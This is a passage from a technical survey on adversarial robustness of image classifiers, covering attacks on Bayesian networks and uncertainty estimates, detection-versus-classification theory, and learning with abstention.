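They also found that a detector can succeed on handwritten digits because of quirks of that data set. One detector looked for unusual variation in directions where ordinary pictures hardly vary. It worked on digits because the border pixels there are almost always black, and a typical attack changes them. On CIFAR-10, the same test found no difference between attacked and ordinary pictures. The attacked digits were off the data manifold in a way that an attacker could avoid by leaving the border alone.

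### A test of four Bayesian methods

These attacks left open whether better approximations to the posterior would withstand attack. Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, tested four: HMC, Monte Carlo dropout, a separate Gaussian distribution for each weight, and function-space variational inference, a newer method that approximates the distribution of the network's outputs. They attacked with 40 steps of projected gradient descent, averaging the predictions of ten posterior draws at each step. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, the L-infinity limits were 0.3 for digits, 0.1 for Fashion-MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

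The second of three tasks, after accuracy, was to detect adversarial examples in a set of pictures, half of them unaltered and half attacked. The system first rejects the pictures it is least certain about, and its score is its accuracy on the rest, averaged over rejection rates from 0% to 99%. Random rejection scores 50%. Feng and colleagues give 87.5% and 12.5% as the best and worst possible scores, but they calculate these as if the accuracy curve were a straight line. The exact values are about 85% and 15% if the network gets every unaltered picture right and every attacked one wrong.

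The detection test adds a second stage to the attack. After 40 steps that change the label, 40 more lower the total entropy within the same limit. The table gives the results for digits and CIFAR-10. HMC required too much computation for the larger CIFAR-10 network.

| Method | Accuracy under attack, digits | Accuracy under attack, CIFAR-10 | Detection score, digits | Detection score, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
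| HMC | 0.6% | – | 60.2% | – |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.5% | 4.2% | 27.3% | 19.7% |
| Gaussian for each weight | 0.6% | 5.3% | 20.3% | 19.9% |
| Function-space inference | 0.6% | 5.2% | 17.5% | 20.1% |
| Ordinary network | 1.1% | 4.7% | – | – |

The Bayesian networks were no more accurate under attack than the ordinary one, and Feng and colleagues found no marked advantage at smaller limits either. Most of the detection scores are far below 50%, so the systems rejected unaltered pictures before attacked ones. The second stage was hardly necessary on CIFAR-10, because the plain attack, which aimed only at the label, had already reduced the detection scores to between 20% and 23%.

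HMC scored 60.2% on digits, which is better than random rejection, although Feng and colleagues write that all the methods failed. On Fashion-MNIST it scored 41.3%, worse than random but well above the other three methods. A more accurate posterior therefore seems to give better uncertainty estimates under attack, though not nearly good enough to rely on.

Detection scores on CIFAR-10 were very different against the one-step attack, between 77% and 85%, partly because the attack left many pictures correctly classified. This probably explains why Rawat and colleagues saw uncertainty rise as accuracy fell.

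The third task was to reject pictures of the wrong kind, such as house numbers given to a network trained on CIFAR-10. Without an attack, the three Bayesian methods tested on CIFAR-10 scored between 77% and 81%, close to the best possible. Feng and colleagues then altered the house numbers to lower the network's uncertainty about them. All three scores fell to about 15%, the worst possible, so the systems rejected nearly all the legitimate pictures before any house number. For HMC trained on digits and given pictures of clothing, the score fell from 84% to 47%.

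### Errors in the earlier experiments

Feng and colleagues also examined the published code behind the earlier claims. In Smith and Gal's experiment, they found that the normalisation layers were still in training mode, so the layers adjusted to each batch of pictures. Because the code processed unaltered, noisy and attacked pictures in separate batches, the detector could pick up differences between the batches. The code also clipped the noisy pictures to values between 0 and 1 on a scale that runs to 255, which made them nearly blank and almost identical. The network was very certain about these pictures, which counted as legitimate, so the detector looked better than it was. After corrections, detection was no better than random.

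All the examined code mistakenly applied a second softmax. Bayesian networks average probabilities, so their output has already gone through a softmax, but standard attack software is designed for raw scores and applies another. With ten classes, a confidence of 100% becomes 23%, because $e^1/(e^1 + 9e^0) = 0.23$. These much flatter probabilities weaken the attack.

Carbone and colleagues had also averaged the gradients of the individual networks' losses. A stronger attack uses the gradient of the loss of the averaged prediction. A formula in Rawat and colleagues' paper shows that this attack weights each network's gradient by that network's confidence in the correct label, whereas plain averaging weights all the gradients equally. If one network's confidence has fallen to 1% and another's is still 90%, the second gets 99% of the weight, so the stronger attack concentrates on the network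 it has not yet fooled.

The class scores in Carbone and colleagues' networks were also so large that many gradients rounded to zero. After Feng and colleagues fixed these problems, projected gradient descent reduced the HMC network's accuracy on digits to 2.2%, compared with the reported 97.0%. For the network with a Gaussian distribution for each weight, accuracy fell to 0.1%, compared with the reported 93.8%.

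The journal accepted the 2025 paper by Bortolussi and colleagues in March 2024, before Feng and colleagues published their results, so the paper is not a reply to them. It uses a limit of 0.1 for digits, a third of Feng and colleagues' limit, and this weaker attack may explain part of the difference in results.

### Theory after the tests

Feng and colleagues refute the claim that Bayesian networks are robust in practice merely because they are Bayesian. They dispute the experiments that seemed to confirm the vanishing-gradient theory for real networks, but not the theory itself in the infinite limit.

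The tests do not refute Gal and Smith's theorem either, because it is conditional. If a Bayesian network is confidently wrong on slightly altered pictures, either it does not meet the theorem's conditions or its balls with different labels are too close together for the limit in question. The tests cannot show which. Feng and colleagues drew only 100 samples from the posterior of their HMC network, which had about 100,000 weights, so even that network was far from ideal. How larger networks would behave with HMC is an open question.

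The hypothesis that adversarial images lie off the data manifold is harder to judge. The holes in dropout uncertainty suggest that these images may well lie off the manifold even when the network's uncertainty is low. Gal and Smith's artificial digits support the hypothesis, but nobody can calculate the true probability of a photograph as they could for those digits. Carlini and Wagner's density result on CIFAR-10 shows only that the network's own features are a poor guide to that probability.

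Some newer work trains Bayesian models to resist attacks instead of expecting them to be robust already. *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) replaces the ordinary loss in the posterior with the loss under attack. This posterior was consistently more robust in the paper's experiments, which cover linear regression but not deep networks. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) trains Bayesian networks on digits and two small regression problems. It tests them with Feng and colleagues' two-stage attack and compares them with an undefended Bayesian network.

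Feng and colleagues had called for Bayesian defences of this kind, but cautioned that earlier attempts had replaced the training data with attacked pictures, so the result no longer approximated the posterior for the original data. A network trained that way may be more robust, but its uncertainty no longer has the usual Bayesian interpretation.

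## Attacks on the uncertainty estimate itself

An attacker can leave the label alone and change only the confidence attached to it. This does damage wherever a threshold or a person acts on that confidence. In 2023, Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, divided such attacks by direction. If $U(x)$ is the system's uncertainty about an input $x$ and $S$ is the perturbation set, the two kinds are

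$$\text{overconfidence: } \min_{\delta\in S} U(x+\delta) \qquad\quad \text{underconfidence: } \max_{\delta\in S} U(x+\delta)$$

An *overconfidence attack* makes the system report low uncertainty for wrong answers. One of the paper's examples is software that counts a crowd from video and shows police officers how uncertain the count is. In bad light the count may be far too low, and the attack hides the high uncertainty that would have warned them. An *underconfidence attack* makes the system abstain on inputs it could have handled, or pass them to a person. A doctor who rechecks only the uncertain tumour outlines would then have to recheck all of them.

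### Reversing the ranking

Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, combined both directions. Their attack lowers the confidence of correct predictions and raises that of wrong ones, without changing any label. If $f_{\hat y}$ is the confidence in the predicted label $\hat y$, the objective is

$$\min_{\delta\in S}\; \gamma\, f_{\hat y}(x+\delta) \quad \text{while } \hat y \text{ remains the prediction,}$$

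with $\gamma = 1$ for a correct prediction and $\gamma = -1$ for a wrong one. In one example, a network was sure about a picture of a tank and unsure about a pair of binoculars that it also called a tank. After the attack it was more confident about the binoculars.

Accuracy stays the same, so an operator who monitors only the error rate won't notice the attack. The changes to the input can also be smaller than in an ordinary attack, because no image has to cross the boundary between classes. If a correct prediction has a confidence of 90% and a wrong one 60%, moving them to 70% and 75% is enough to swap their order.

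The table gives the error rate among accepted ImageNet pictures, averaged over all acceptance rates, when the attacker has the model's weights. The limits on pixel changes use a scale from 0 to 1, so 0.0005 is about an eighth of a brightness level and 0.005 is about 1.3 levels. The last column gives the average if every wrong answer had higher confidence than every correct one, which is $e\,(1 + \ln(1/e))$ for an overall error rate $e$.

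| Uncertainty estimate | No attack | Limit 0.0005 | Limit 0.005 | Worst possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, ResNet-50 | 7.0% | 26.9% | 55.5% | 58.2% |
| Ensemble of 5 ResNet-50s | 6.4% | 15.5% | 52.3% | 55.9% |
| Ensemble of 10 ResNet-50s | 6.3% | 13.4% | 51.1% | 55.6% |
| Softmax, MobileNetV2 | 9.0% | 37.7% | 62.5% | 63.8% |
| Monte Carlo dropout, MobileNetV2 | 9.5% | 34.3% | 62.3% | 63.8% |

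At the larger limit, the attack almost completely reversed the ranking for every method. A user who kept only the 20% most confident predictions from EfficientNet, another image network, would have kept almost nothing but errors. Ensembles helped at the smaller limit, and larger ensembles helped more, but most of that advantage was gone at 0.005.

The attack on dropout worked even though it targeted the ordinary softmax confidence with dropout switched off. At the larger limit, it did more harm than attacking the dropout uncertainty directly. Measuring epistemic uncertainty by the variance between dropout runs was no safer, with the average error rate on MobileNetV2 rising from 12.0% to 62.4% under attack.

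SelectiveNet is a network with an extra output that learns when to abstain. Galil and El-Yaniv attacked it on CIFAR-10. With one choice of internal network, the attack raised the error rate among accepted answers from 0.67% to 8.29% at the same acceptance rate of 78%.

The smallest changes may be hard to use in an attack. An ordinary image file stores brightness in whole levels, so saving the altered picture would erase a change of an eighth of a level. The attacker would have to feed unrounded numbers to the network or use the larger limit, where some of the changes would survive rounding.

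An attacker without the target network's weights needs larger changes to the input. Galil and El-Yaniv computed the changes on ten ResNet-50 networks and used only the target's predicted labels. With EfficientNet as the target, the average error rate rose from 6.9% to 18.5% when changes were limited to 0.005, and to 30.1% when the limit was 0.05.

The attacker also needs to know which predictions are correct, which seriously limits large-scale attacks. A more accurate model could supply good guesses. Some attackers would not care whether the predictions are correct. For example, someone who wants to bankrupt a lender could raise the model's confidence in every prediction that a borrower will repay.

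### Overconfidence without labels

Ledda and colleagues' attacks do not need the correct labels. In their 2023 experiments they tested only overconfidence attacks, mostly on CIFAR-10, and compared three ways to make a set of random networks look certain:

- reduce the variance between their predictions directly
- push their average prediction towards the most likely wrong class, as Carlini and Wagner had done
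- push it towards the class it already favours

Pushing the input towards the class the model already favoured worked best and left accuracy intact. An attack that aims for a wrong class has to cross the decision boundary, where uncertainty is high, before it can lower the uncertainty.

The researchers also mixed 600 CIFAR-10 pictures with 900 from CIFAR-100, whose classes the networks had never seen, and attacked the CIFAR-100 pictures. As the limit on the size of the changes grew, the systems started to reject the CIFAR-10 pictures before the CIFAR-100 ones, much as the Bayesian networks did in the test with altered house numbers.

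In image segmentation, where a network assigns a class to every pixel, uncertainty is high along the edges of objects, and lowering the variance directly had little effect there. A more effective attack made the network assign one class, usually "background", to the whole image. This removed the edges and most of the uncertainty with them, but it also changed the predicted labels.

Ledda and colleagues concluded that deep ensembles were the least robust method they tested, whereas Galil and El-Yaniv found them more resilient than single networks. These results are compatible because the two papers used different comparisons and measures. Ledda and colleagues compared ensembles with networks trained with dropout and measured how far an attack could lower the uncertainty. At a perturbation limit of 8/255, their attacks reduced the variance between ensemble members to about $10^{-6}$, compared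 with $10^{-4}$ for the dropout networks. Galil and El-Yaniv examined whether an attack could give wrong answers higher confidence than correct ones. Neither paper gives much reason to trust any of these methods against an attacker who has the network's weights.

### Whether adversarial training protects confidence

In 2025, Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, in *On the robustness of adversarial training against uncertainty attacks*, argued that networks trained to keep their labels under attack also keep more reliable uncertainty estimates, with no special defence. Their theory covers two classes and unlimited data. Suppose that pictures like $x$ belong to class A with probability $z$, and the network gives class A a confidence of $\alpha$. Ordinary training minimises the average loss at $\alpha = z$, which is perfect calibration. In adversarial training, an attacker can lower the confidence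 in the correct class by some amount $\beta$, so the average loss becomes

$$-z\,\log(\alpha-\beta) - (1-z)\,\log(1-\alpha-\beta).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\alpha = z - \beta\,(2z-1).$$

With $z = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the best confidence is 74% instead of 90%. Adversarial training therefore makes a network underconfident. Ledda and colleagues infer that an overconfidence attack must lower the uncertainty by more, because it starts from a higher level. An underconfidence attack is most effective at the boundary between the classes, which a robust network keeps the attacker from reaching.

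The argument about overconfidence is fairly weak. In the same model, an attacker can also raise the confidence by $\beta$, from 74% to 94%, which is above the true 90%. In general the attacker reaches $z + 2\beta(1-z)$, which is never below $z$. A simpler explanation may account for more of the protection. Adversarial training reduces how far an attack can move the scores, and therefore the confidence. TRADES has a term that penalises such movement directly.

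The researchers took 23 adversarially trained networks from RobustBench and attacked each image both to raise and to lower the entropy of the network's prediction, using 150 steps of projected gradient descent. They call the difference between the highest and lowest entropy they reached the *uncertainty span*. With natural logarithms, entropy is at most 2.30 for CIFAR-10's ten classes and 6.91 for ImageNet's 1,000.

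| Networks | Limit | Average uncertainty span | Share of the maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 on CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.34 to 0.92 | 15% to 40% |
| 8 on ImageNet | 4/255 | 1.35 to 2.27 | 20% to 33% |

The table leaves out one CIFAR-10 network with a span of 0.15, which Ledda and colleagues mark as unreliable because its design probably masks gradients.

High robust accuracy did not guarantee a small span. On CIFAR-10, the network with the largest span had a robust accuracy of 63.9%, while the one with the smallest had 52.5%. Another test measured how well the entropy of six networks separated CIFAR-10 pictures from pictures of unfamiliar classes. Attacks on the unfamiliar pictures lowered the AUROC from 0.82–0.84 to 0.64–0.68 for five networks, and from 0.84 to 0.35, worse than chance, for the sixth.

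All 23 classifiers were defended networks, so their spans cannot show how much adversarial training helped. The only direct comparison is in segmentation, where the span was 2.64 out of a possible 3.04 for an ordinary network and 0.25 for an adversarially trained one, but the two networks also had different designs.

Galil and El-Yaniv found no significant benefit from adversarial training. Their adversarially trained EfficientNet had an average error rate of 57.0% at a limit of 0.005, against 55.3% for the ordinary version. At 0.0005, however, its error rate was about half that of the ordinary version, 14.5% against 29.2%. Its training method uses adversarial examples mainly to improve ordinary image recognition, so this EfficientNet is probably not representative of the RobustBench networks.

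An uncertainty estimate can be stable under attack and still be inaccurate. The CIFAR-10 network with the smallest reliable span is right on 85.7% of unaltered pictures, but its average confidence is about 39 percentage points lower. This underconfidence makes it hard to push into overconfidence. Even after an attack meant to do so, its confidence was 29 points below its accuracy. An operator who relied on its confidence would abstain far too often even with no attacker present. On ImageNet, the same attack made half of the networks overconfident, by up to 28 points.

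### Training for low confidence under attack

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, made low confidence under attack the goal of training. Their network does not have to classify an attacked picture correctly, so long as it is unsure enough for the system to reject it. Half of each training batch is unaltered. For the other half, an attack looks for the change that gives some wrong class the highest confidence. The network then learns to match a blend of the correct label and an even spread over all $K$ classes:

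$$\lambda \cdot (\text{correct label}) + (1-\lambda)\cdot\frac{1}{K}, \qquad \lambda = \Big(1-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty}{\varepsilon}\Big)^{10}$$

With ten classes, the target confidence in the correct class is 100% for the unaltered picture, 41% at a tenth of the perturbation limit and 10% at the limit. Stutz and colleagues expected the network to stay unsure beyond the limit too, since assigning every class equal probability is sensible anywhere far from the data. Ordinary adversarial training trains the network to answer confidently up to the limit and sets no target beyond it.

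In the tests, the system rejected every picture below a confidence threshold, set to reject at most 1% of correctly classified unaltered pictures. The table gives the error rate under attack among the pictures that an attacker could get past the threshold. Both networks could reject pictures and had trained only on L-infinity changes of up to 0.03. SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers.

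| Data and attack | Confidence-calibrated training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 0.03 | 68.4% | 62.7% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 0.06 | 92.4% | 93.7% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 distance 2 | 52.2% | 98.4% |
| SVHN, L-infinity 0.03 | 39.1% | 56.0% |
| SVHN, L-infinity 0.06 | 53.1% | 88.4% |
| SVHN, L2 distance 2 | 29.0% | 99.4% |

The method did much better than adversarial training against L2 changes, which neither network had trained on. It also had a lower error rate on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures, 10.1% without rejection, compared with 16.6% for adversarial training. But on CIFAR-10 more than half of the attacks still succeeded.

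Stutz and colleagues already used adaptive attacks. They ran seven methods, most of which maximised the confidence in a wrong class, with 84 restarts in total, and counted the worst result for each picture. On SVHN, the strongest single run produced an error rate of 23.6% on their network, and all the runs together produced 39.1%. For adversarial training, the corresponding rates were 52.1% and 56.0%. Stutz and colleagues take the larger gap to mean that their network is harder to attack. It is also a warning sign, because an error rate that keeps rising as attacks are added may well rise further.

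The method is also highly vulnerable to underconfidence attacks. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) reports this for handwritten digits. By the usual measure, a picture is safe if the network classifies the original correctly and every allowed change leads to either the correct label or a rejection. With changes limited to 0.4, 75.5% of the digits were safe, and the network rejected only 1.8% of unaltered digits. For 99.3% of the digits, however, some change of no more than 0.02 made the network reject the picture. An attacker could therefore flood the human reviewers with rejected pictures by making changes too small to see. The vulnerability arises because the network is trained to lower its confidence steeply close to the original picture.

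### An operator who manufactures uncertainty

The operator can misuse abstention too. For example, a bank that wants to turn away applicants from one district can lower its model's confidence in its predictions for them, then refuse or delay their applications on the grounds of uncertainty. If the model instead wrongly predicted that they would default, a check of its errors could expose this.

In *Confidential Guardian*, Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) showed that it is practical to train a model to have low confidence in a chosen region of inputs. Their training method, Mirage, still gives the correct label slightly more confidence than the others in that region, so the model's predictions remain accurate.

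Their countermeasure starts with calibration. An auditor runs the model on a reference data set and compares its confidence with how often it is right. If the model reports 55% confidence for a group of applicants but is right about 95% of them, its uncertainty about that group is not genuine. The bank could still show the auditor made-up confidence values, so the scheme also requires a *zero-knowledge proof*, a cryptographic method that lets the bank prove that a particular model produced each reported confidence without revealing the model's weights.

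The check can work only if the reference data include enough people like those the bank is targeting. Underconfidence can also be unintentional, as in the adversarially trained network with a gap of 39 points. An auditor would therefore have to compare the gap across groups of applicants, since a model that is unintentionally underconfident should be underconfident about most groups.

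## What the option to abstain can and cannot add

Detectors and confidence thresholds rest on the assumption that noticing an attacked picture is easier than classifying it correctly. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that if computing time doesn't matter, detecting changes of size up to $\varepsilon$ is as hard as correctly classifying changes of size up to $\varepsilon/2$.

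### From a detector to a classifier

A detector here is a classifier that may also reject an input. As before, it is *safe* on a picture at distance $\varepsilon$ if it labels the original correctly and either rejects or correctly labels each version within $\varepsilon$. Rejecting the original counts as a failure, since otherwise a detector that rejected everything would be safe on every picture.

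Suppose a detector is safe on the picture $x$ at distance $\varepsilon$, and an attacker moves $x$ by at most $\varepsilon/2$, to $\hat x$. Tramèr's classifier labels $\hat x$ as follows:

1. Run the detector on $\hat x$. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects, search all inputs within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that the detector accepts, and return the label of that input.
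3. If there is no such input, return a random label.

If the detector accepts $\hat x$, its label is correct, because $\hat x$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. If it rejects $\hat x$, the search always finds an input that the detector accepts, because the detector accepts $x$ and $x$ is within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$. The search may find a different input $x'$ first, but the detector's label for $x'$ is also correct, because $x'$ and $x$ are each within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ and therefore within $\varepsilon$ of each other.

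So if a detector is safe on 75% of test pictures at 8/255, the classifier has at least 75% robust accuracy at 4/255. Its standard accuracy is at least as high as the detector's, because it copies every label the detector gives.

Tramèr compares this to codes that protect messages from noise. Suppose a sender transmits each bit three times, as 000 or 111. The receiver can detect one or two flipped bits, because it takes three flips to turn one valid message into the other. But the receiver can correct only one flipped bit, by choosing the nearest valid message. If two bits of 000 flip, the result is closer to 111. Unaltered pictures correspond to the valid messages, and the attack corresponds to the noise. In both cases, correction works up to half the distance that detection does.

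### From a classifier to a detector

A classifier that is robust at $\varepsilon/2$ also gives a detector for changes of up to $\varepsilon$. The detector runs the classifier on $\hat x$ and rejects if any input within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ gets a different label. The midpoint between $x$ and $\hat x$ is within $\varepsilon/2$ of both. The classifier labels this midpoint correctly because it is robust around $x$. If the detector accepts, $\hat x$ has the same label as the midpoint, so its label is correct too.

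This direction lowers standard accuracy, because the detector also rejects every unaltered picture that has an input within $\varepsilon/2$ that the classifier labels differently. Its standard accuracy therefore drops to the classifier's robust accuracy. For example, a detector built from the leading CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench would be safe on at most 73.7% of pictures at $\varepsilon = 16/255$, and would reject at least one in five of the unaltered pictures that the network classifies correctly.

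A certified classifier can replace the exhaustive search by rejecting every input it cannot certify, but it will then also reject some inputs that are robust. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) aims to make such detection fast enough for real-time use. It relies on the inequality behind Lipschitz certificates, which implies that after a successful attack of size at most $\varepsilon$ on an $L$-Lipschitz network, the margin is at most $\sqrt{2}L\varepsilon$. Rejecting every input whose margin is within this bound therefore catches all such attacks.

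But $L$ is large for ordinary networks. For the ResNet-56 that Brau and colleagues examined, the threshold at an L2 distance of 36/255 would be about 20 or more, roughly twice the margin of their example picture. The detector would therefore reject that picture even without an attack.

### What 14 published detectors implied

The theorem gives a quick test of any new detector: compare its claimed accuracy at $\varepsilon$ with the best known classifier at $\varepsilon/2$. Tramèr applied it to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the claims implied a classifier more robust than the best of the time, which none of the papers had mentioned. These are some of the results:

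| Data and limit for the detector | Year of the detector | Claimed accuracy with detection | Best classifier at half the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 2.7 | 2017 | 43% | 36% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 2.9 | 2019 | 75% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 20/255 | 2018 | 81% | 59% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 2019 | 66% | 79% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 10/255 | 2017 | 76% | 30% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 2/255 | 2019 | 30% | 55% |

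Feinman and colleagues built the detector in the first row. The claimed accuracies are cautious estimates, because Tramèr often had to add up separate error rates. For example, one detector missed 19% of attacks, raised false alarms on 20% of unaltered pictures and had a standard error rate of 5%. These add up to 44%, which leaves a claimed accuracy of at least 56%. Some pictures may be counted twice in that sum, so the accuracy originally claimed could be higher.

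A few of the 12 exceeded the best classifier only slightly, in one case with 7% compared with 5%. Others still look implausible by current standards. The third row implies a classifier with 81% robust accuracy at 10/255, but today's best classifiers reach at most 75% even at 8/255. The claim for another detector was 74% on handwritten digits for L2 changes of up to 8.9, which is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest picture of a different digit.

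The main cause was weak testing. Most of the detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks that were not designed to evade them, and adaptive attacks later broke several. Carlini and Wagner had already broken ten detectors this way in 2017.

Passing the test is only weak evidence that a detector works. Stutz and colleagues' network was safe on 75.5% of digits at a limit of 0.4, which implies a classifier with 75.5% robust accuracy at 0.2. That accuracy is unremarkable, since adversarial training reaches about 90% at the larger limit of 0.3. The definition of "safe" also does not account for the network's weakness to underconfidence attacks, because a detector can reject every altered picture without penalty.

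Results for certified methods, which weak attacks cannot inflate, closely match the theorem's prediction, though the comparison includes only one detector at two limits. The detector certified 37% of CIFAR-10 pictures at a limit of 8/255, and a classifier certified 39% at 4/255. With both limits doubled, the detector certified 32% and the classifier 33%. Tramèr also considers the theorem less informative here, because a classifier with unlimited time could certify more pictures by checking every input within the limit.

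### Computing time and the factor of two

Nobody can run Tramèr's classifier on real pictures because it would have to search too many variations of each one. For a CIFAR-10 detector with a limit of 8/255, the search covers changes of up to four brightness levels in each of 3,072 values. Each value has nine possibilities, which gives about $10^{2931}$ pictures. So a fast detector might exist even where no fast classifier is equally robust.

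Tramèr doubts that extra computing time would help much, because robustness seems to be limited by data. Adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training pictures and still do far worse on new ones. The constructed classifier also uses its extra computation only when it labels a picture, not during training. This argument is weaker now than it was in 2022, because Bartoldson and colleagues have since raised robust accuracy by using computation to generate 300 million pictures.

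Limits that hold for all classifiers, however slow, also hold for detectors. For example, Tsipras and colleagues' cap on robust accuracy at a given standard accuracy applies to detectors at twice the distance. (Tramèr's paper gives half the distance, apparently by mistake.) Results about computational difficulty do not carry over, so an efficient detector might still exist for some artificial tasks where learning a robust classifier is provably hard under standard cryptographic assumptions.

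The factor of two is a real benefit of abstaining. Among the CIFAR-10 networks trained with one-step attacks, halving the limit from 4/255 to 2/255 raised robust accuracy by 13 points.

The proof also requires a true distance, and sticker size is not one, because two stickers in opposite corners add up to a change that no single sticker of that size could make. Whether a similar result holds for stickers is an open question.

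### When the learner sees the whole test set

The option to abstain can add much more if the system sees all its inputs before it decides which to answer. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, drop the perturbation set entirely and let the attacker submit anything. They assume the following:

- There are two classes, and one fixed rule $f$ gives the correct label of every possible input.
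- The rule belongs to a known family with VC dimension $d$. This is the largest number of inputs that the rules in the family can label in every possible way. For rules of the form "positive above some threshold" it is 1, because no such rule makes the smaller of two numbers positive and the larger negative.
- The learner has $n$ correctly labelled training inputs, drawn independently from one distribution.
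- The learner sees all $n$ test inputs, without labels, before it chooses which to reject. The attacker may have replaced any number of them, knowing the training data, the trained classifier and the algorithm.

Their algorithm, Rejectron, has a tolerated error rate $e$ and works like this:

1. Train a classifier $h$ from the family that fits all the training labels.
2. Look for another rule in the family that agrees with $h$ on every training input but disagrees with it on more than a share $e$ of the test inputs, counting only those not yet rejected.
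3. If there is one, reject every input on which the two disagree and go back to step 2. If not, stop and answer the rest with $h$.

The true rule $f$ also fits all the training labels, so if $h$ still answered more than a share $e$ of the test inputs wrongly, $f$ would qualify in step 2 and the algorithm would not have stopped. False alarms are rare because Rejectron never rejects a training input, and genuine test inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs. Rejectron also runs for at most $1/e$ rounds, which keeps the rejected region simple enough for false alarms to stay rare on new inputs.

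A deep ensemble also measures disagreement, but only among a few networks, while Rejectron searches every rule that fits the training data for the one that disagrees most.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the share of test inputs answered wrongly and the share of genuine inputs rejected are both at most

$$e = \sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}\log_2 2n} + \frac{1}{n}\log_2\frac{1}{\delta}.$$

For $d = 10$ and 99% confidence, this is 17% with 10,000 training inputs and 2% with a million. Learning without an attacker needs far less data, since its error shrinks roughly like $d/n$ instead of $\sqrt{d/n}$. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some families no method can improve on the square-root rate.

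The learner has to see the test set because an attacker who finds one misclassified input that a fixed detector accepts can submit it $n$ times and cause an error on every input. In the full test set, the copies form a dense cluster that Rejectron can reject. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) points out that such algorithms are still not robust to small perturbations in the usual sense. They may abstain on a slightly altered picture, but they do not recover its label.

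The guarantee is uninformative for large neural networks. Their VC dimension usually grows with the number of weights, so for a network with millions of weights the bound is above 100% on any ordinary image collection. Step 2 is also computationally hard, even for simple families. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) proved in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that accepting or rejecting the test set as a whole is no easier, unless one makes assumptions about the training distribution. Even for linear classifiers, both tasks are at least as hard as a long-standing open problem about learning logical formulas. However, they found an efficient method for linear classifiers when the learner can request labels for inputs of its choice before seeing the test set.

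Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Two Heads are Better than One*, tested the idea on images with the usual small perturbations. A version of Rejectron reached only 14.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under an adaptive attack. Their method trains adversarially on the training images and the unlabelled test images, then rejects any image whose predicted label a small further attack can change. It reached 73.9% if rejecting an attacked image counts as a success.

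Most of that gain came from rejection. Accuracy fell to 51.6% without rejection, but only to 72.5% when the test pictures were left out of training. Part of the protection may also come from the attacker not seeing the final network, which the defender trains after the attacker has submitted the pictures. For a fixed adversarially trained network with rejection, the paper reports 63.4% in one experiment and 45.8% in another, so it is hard to say how much rejection adds on its own.

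### When inputs arrive one at a time

*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) studies a learner that must respond to each input before seeing the next. In each of $T$ rounds, the attacker either inserts any input it likes or lets through a genuine one, drawn from a fixed distribution. The learner answers or abstains without knowing whether the input is genuine, and then finds out the correct label. Wrong answers always count against the learner, but abstentions count only on genuine inputs.

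Without abstention, an attacker can cause endless errors even when the rule is a threshold on a line. The attacker keeps submitting points inside the interval where, given the labels so far, the threshold could still be. For any deterministic learner, some threshold makes all its answers on these points wrong.

Abstention solves this if the learner knows the distribution of genuine inputs. Let $p$ be the probability that a genuine input falls in the undecided interval. While $p$ is above $1/T$, the learner answers as if the threshold were in the more probable of the two parts into which the input divides the interval. If that is wrong, the threshold is in the other part and $p$ falls by at least half, so the learner can make only about 20 such mistakes in a million rounds. Once $p$ is below $1/T$, the learner abstains on everything in the interval, which affects about one genuine input on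 average. The attacker can insert any number of inputs without changing how $p$ is computed.

Goel and colleagues extended this to every family with a finite VC dimension, and *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) considers noisy labels. In November 2026, Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, reduced the number of errors to at most

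$$\frac{d\,\ln(1+T)}{\ln(4/3)},$$

with at most two genuine inputs rejected on average. For $d = 10$ and a million rounds, that is 480 errors.

Not knowing the distribution makes the problem much harder. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (Edelman and Goel, 2026) proved that the total number of errors and false rejections must then grow at least as fast as $\sqrt{T}$, even for $d = 1$. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) gave the first method that works for every finite $d$, and Blanchard and colleagues improved it to the best possible rate. The table omits constant factors and, in the third row, logarithmic factors.

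| Work | Distribution of genuine inputs | Wrong answers | Genuine inputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues | Known | $d^2\log T$ | $d$ |
| Blanchard and colleagues | Known | $d\log T$ | At most 2 |
| Yu and Blanchard | Unknown | $T^{3/4}$ | $d^2\,T^{3/4}$ |
| Blanchard and colleagues | Unknown | $\sqrt{dT}$ | $\sqrt{dT}$ |

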